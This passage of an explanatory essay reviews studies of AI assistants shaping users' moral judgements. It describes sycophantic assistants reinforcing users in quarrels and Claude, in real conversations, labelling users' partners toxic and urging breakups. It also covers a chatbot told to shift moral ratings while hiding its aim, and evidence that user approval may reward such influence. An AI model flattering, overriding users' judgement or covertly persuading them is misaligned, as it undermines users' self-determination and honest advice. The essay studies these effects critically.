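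Feeling more in the right is also a judgement about one quarrel. Someone may decide they were not at fault this time and still believe as firmly as before that people should apologise when they are at fault. One possible reason for that decision is that the supportive assistants were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Cheng and colleagues did not follow participants for long enough to show whether repeated flattery would change how participants judge quarrels in general.

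The influence in the live experiment was close to operator-directed. The researchers told the assistants which side to take to see how it would affect people, and nobody trained the assistants on the participants' answers. But training on approval could favor supportive replies, since participants rated the supportive assistant's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

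It isn't clear whether people approved because they had changed. They may have enjoyed hearing that they were right, and their greater certainty may have been a side effect. If the people whose opinions moved furthest also gave the highest ratings, that would be some evidence that rewarding approval creates an incentive to change people. Rewarding repeat visits would create a clearer incentive, because people trusted the supportive assistant more and that trust could bring them back.

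People in a quarrel often ask an outsider for advice to find out whether they are being unfair. Flattery interferes with this check on their judgement. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the supportive assistant as "objective" and "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often as participants who used the critical one. Those who most needed a second opinion may therefore have mistaken the assistant's support for impartial advice.

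### Moral verdicts in real conversations

The conversations in these experiments were short and arranged by researchers. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions used language models to sort and summarise the conversations. They looked for the risk that a user might form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't authentically hers, or act against her own values.

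The risk to value judgements arises when someone hands moral questions over to the assistant. A user in a mild case occasionally asks for its opinion, while one in a severe case might say she trusts only its ethical guidance. Severe cases occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. Personal topics were much riskier than technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

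In one group of severe cases, users asked Claude questions about their partners, such as "am I wrong". Claude called the partners manipulative or toxic and told the users to leave, without helping them work out what they valued in a relationship. Users rarely pushed back, and some ended relationships based on these judgments.

The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of the conversations and had taken actions at odds with their own values in 0.018%. They found no case where a user's value judgements had demonstrably become distorted. But they could hardly have found one with their method, because the user would have had to recognise the problem and say so in the same conversation. People may not notice a gradual shift in their standards, and the researchers couldn't compare what the same user said over several months.

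The frequencies are also approximate. The researchers checked the model's ratings against human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level. The scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so the model and the human raters could still often disagree about whether a case is mild or moderate.

To study approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users had come to believe something false. This is some evidence from real users that approval can reward a change in beliefs. But people who come for confirmation may also rate more generously, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply.

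Users gave below-average ratings to conversations with signs that their value judgements or actions had actually become distorted. This is only weak evidence that approval protects people's values, because the signs often included regret. Someone who was pleased that her standards had changed would be less likely to appear in this group and more likely to press thumbs-up.

The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each and had the preference model pick the best. The replies it picked took over the user's judgement about as often as replies chosen without it. So the preference model did not discourage such replies, but it did not clearly reward them either, although users' ratings might have suggested that it would.

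We can't tell from these data whether training caused Claude to give such verdicts. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk became more common among those that were rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not separate changes in the model from changes in who used it and what they confided.

A user can ask an assistant for a verdict without violating the self-determination standard. People have long taken moral advice from friends and priests, and *Who's in Charge?* says that deference is not in itself a problem. A woman who asks Claude about her partner has chosen to ask, and she can ignore the answer. There is more reason for concern if she asks about every disagreement and each answer makes her less inclined to form her own view.

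### Chatbots instructed to persuade

An assistant that flatters people usually leaves them more certain of what they already thought, but a chatbot instructed to persuade can move them away from those views. Teng and colleagues cite two experiments with the language model GPT-4. In one, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with the model lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In the other, by Salvi and colleagues, the model was more persuasive than human debaters on political issues when it had personal information about the people it addressed.

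Teng and colleagues tried to change people's moral judgements with a chatbot. They recruited 54 people at the University of Hong Kong and left out one whose data were incomplete. The other 53, whose average age was about 23, rated how immoral eight acts were on a nine-point scale. In one, a manager promoted a relative who performed badly. After each rating, the participant talked to the chatbot for five minutes. It tried to change the participant's rating for four of the acts, and for the rest it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

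The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. The results were:

| | First rating | Straight after the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

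The average for the acts participants had not discussed barely changed. According to the abstract, the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given straight after the chat. The largest effect at two weeks is 2.069 standard deviations in the abstract and 2.269 in the main text. The direction of the result is the same either way, but its exact size should be treated with caution.

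A more serious problem is regression to the mean. A rating depends partly on chance, so someone who gives an unusually high rating will tend to give a lower one next time, even if nobody tries to persuade her. The chatbot always argued for a lower rating after a high one and a higher rating after a low one, so regression to the mean would have moved the ratings in the same direction as successful persuasion.

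Teng and colleagues tested for this by comparing the persuaded ratings with undiscussed ones that had started on the same side of 5. Right after the chats, only the persuaded ratings had moved, which is fairly good evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the persuaded ratings held steady while the high undiscussed ones fell significantly. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted. But the difference between the two groups had narrowed, so the lasting effect of the chatbot's arguments for leniency was probably smaller than the fall from 7.48 to 6.81.

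The comparison also doesn't show whether the persuasion was necessary. Participants discussed the manager in one condition and cats in the other. Five minutes of careful thought about the manager might have led them to a more moderate judgement without persuasion. A better comparison would be a chatbot that discussed the same act without taking a side, or one that chose its direction at random for every rating. If the second chatbot could move people from a rating of 8 to 9, moderation would not explain the change.

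The influence was operator-directed, since Teng and colleagues gave written instructions to an ordinary commercial language model whose training did not depend on whether participants changed their minds. Anyone with access to such a model could give it similar instructions. An advertiser or a political party would have reasons to do so, and could choose the direction of influence that suited it.

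By the self-determination standard, the conversations had some good features. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful, ask questions and help participants reach a more reflective judgement, but also never to reveal which way it was pushing. A participant who heard about the pressures on the manager could weigh them, but she didn't know that the chatbot would have stressed the harm to his other employees if her first rating had been 3.

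Participants found the persuasive and harmless chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer that participants were unaware of the manipulation, but someone can notice a chatbot's agenda and still find it convincing. Telling participants about the agenda beforehand would make the conversation more like a debate they had agreed to join. The warning might not make them much harder to persuade, since warnings did not protect people who wrote with biased assistants.
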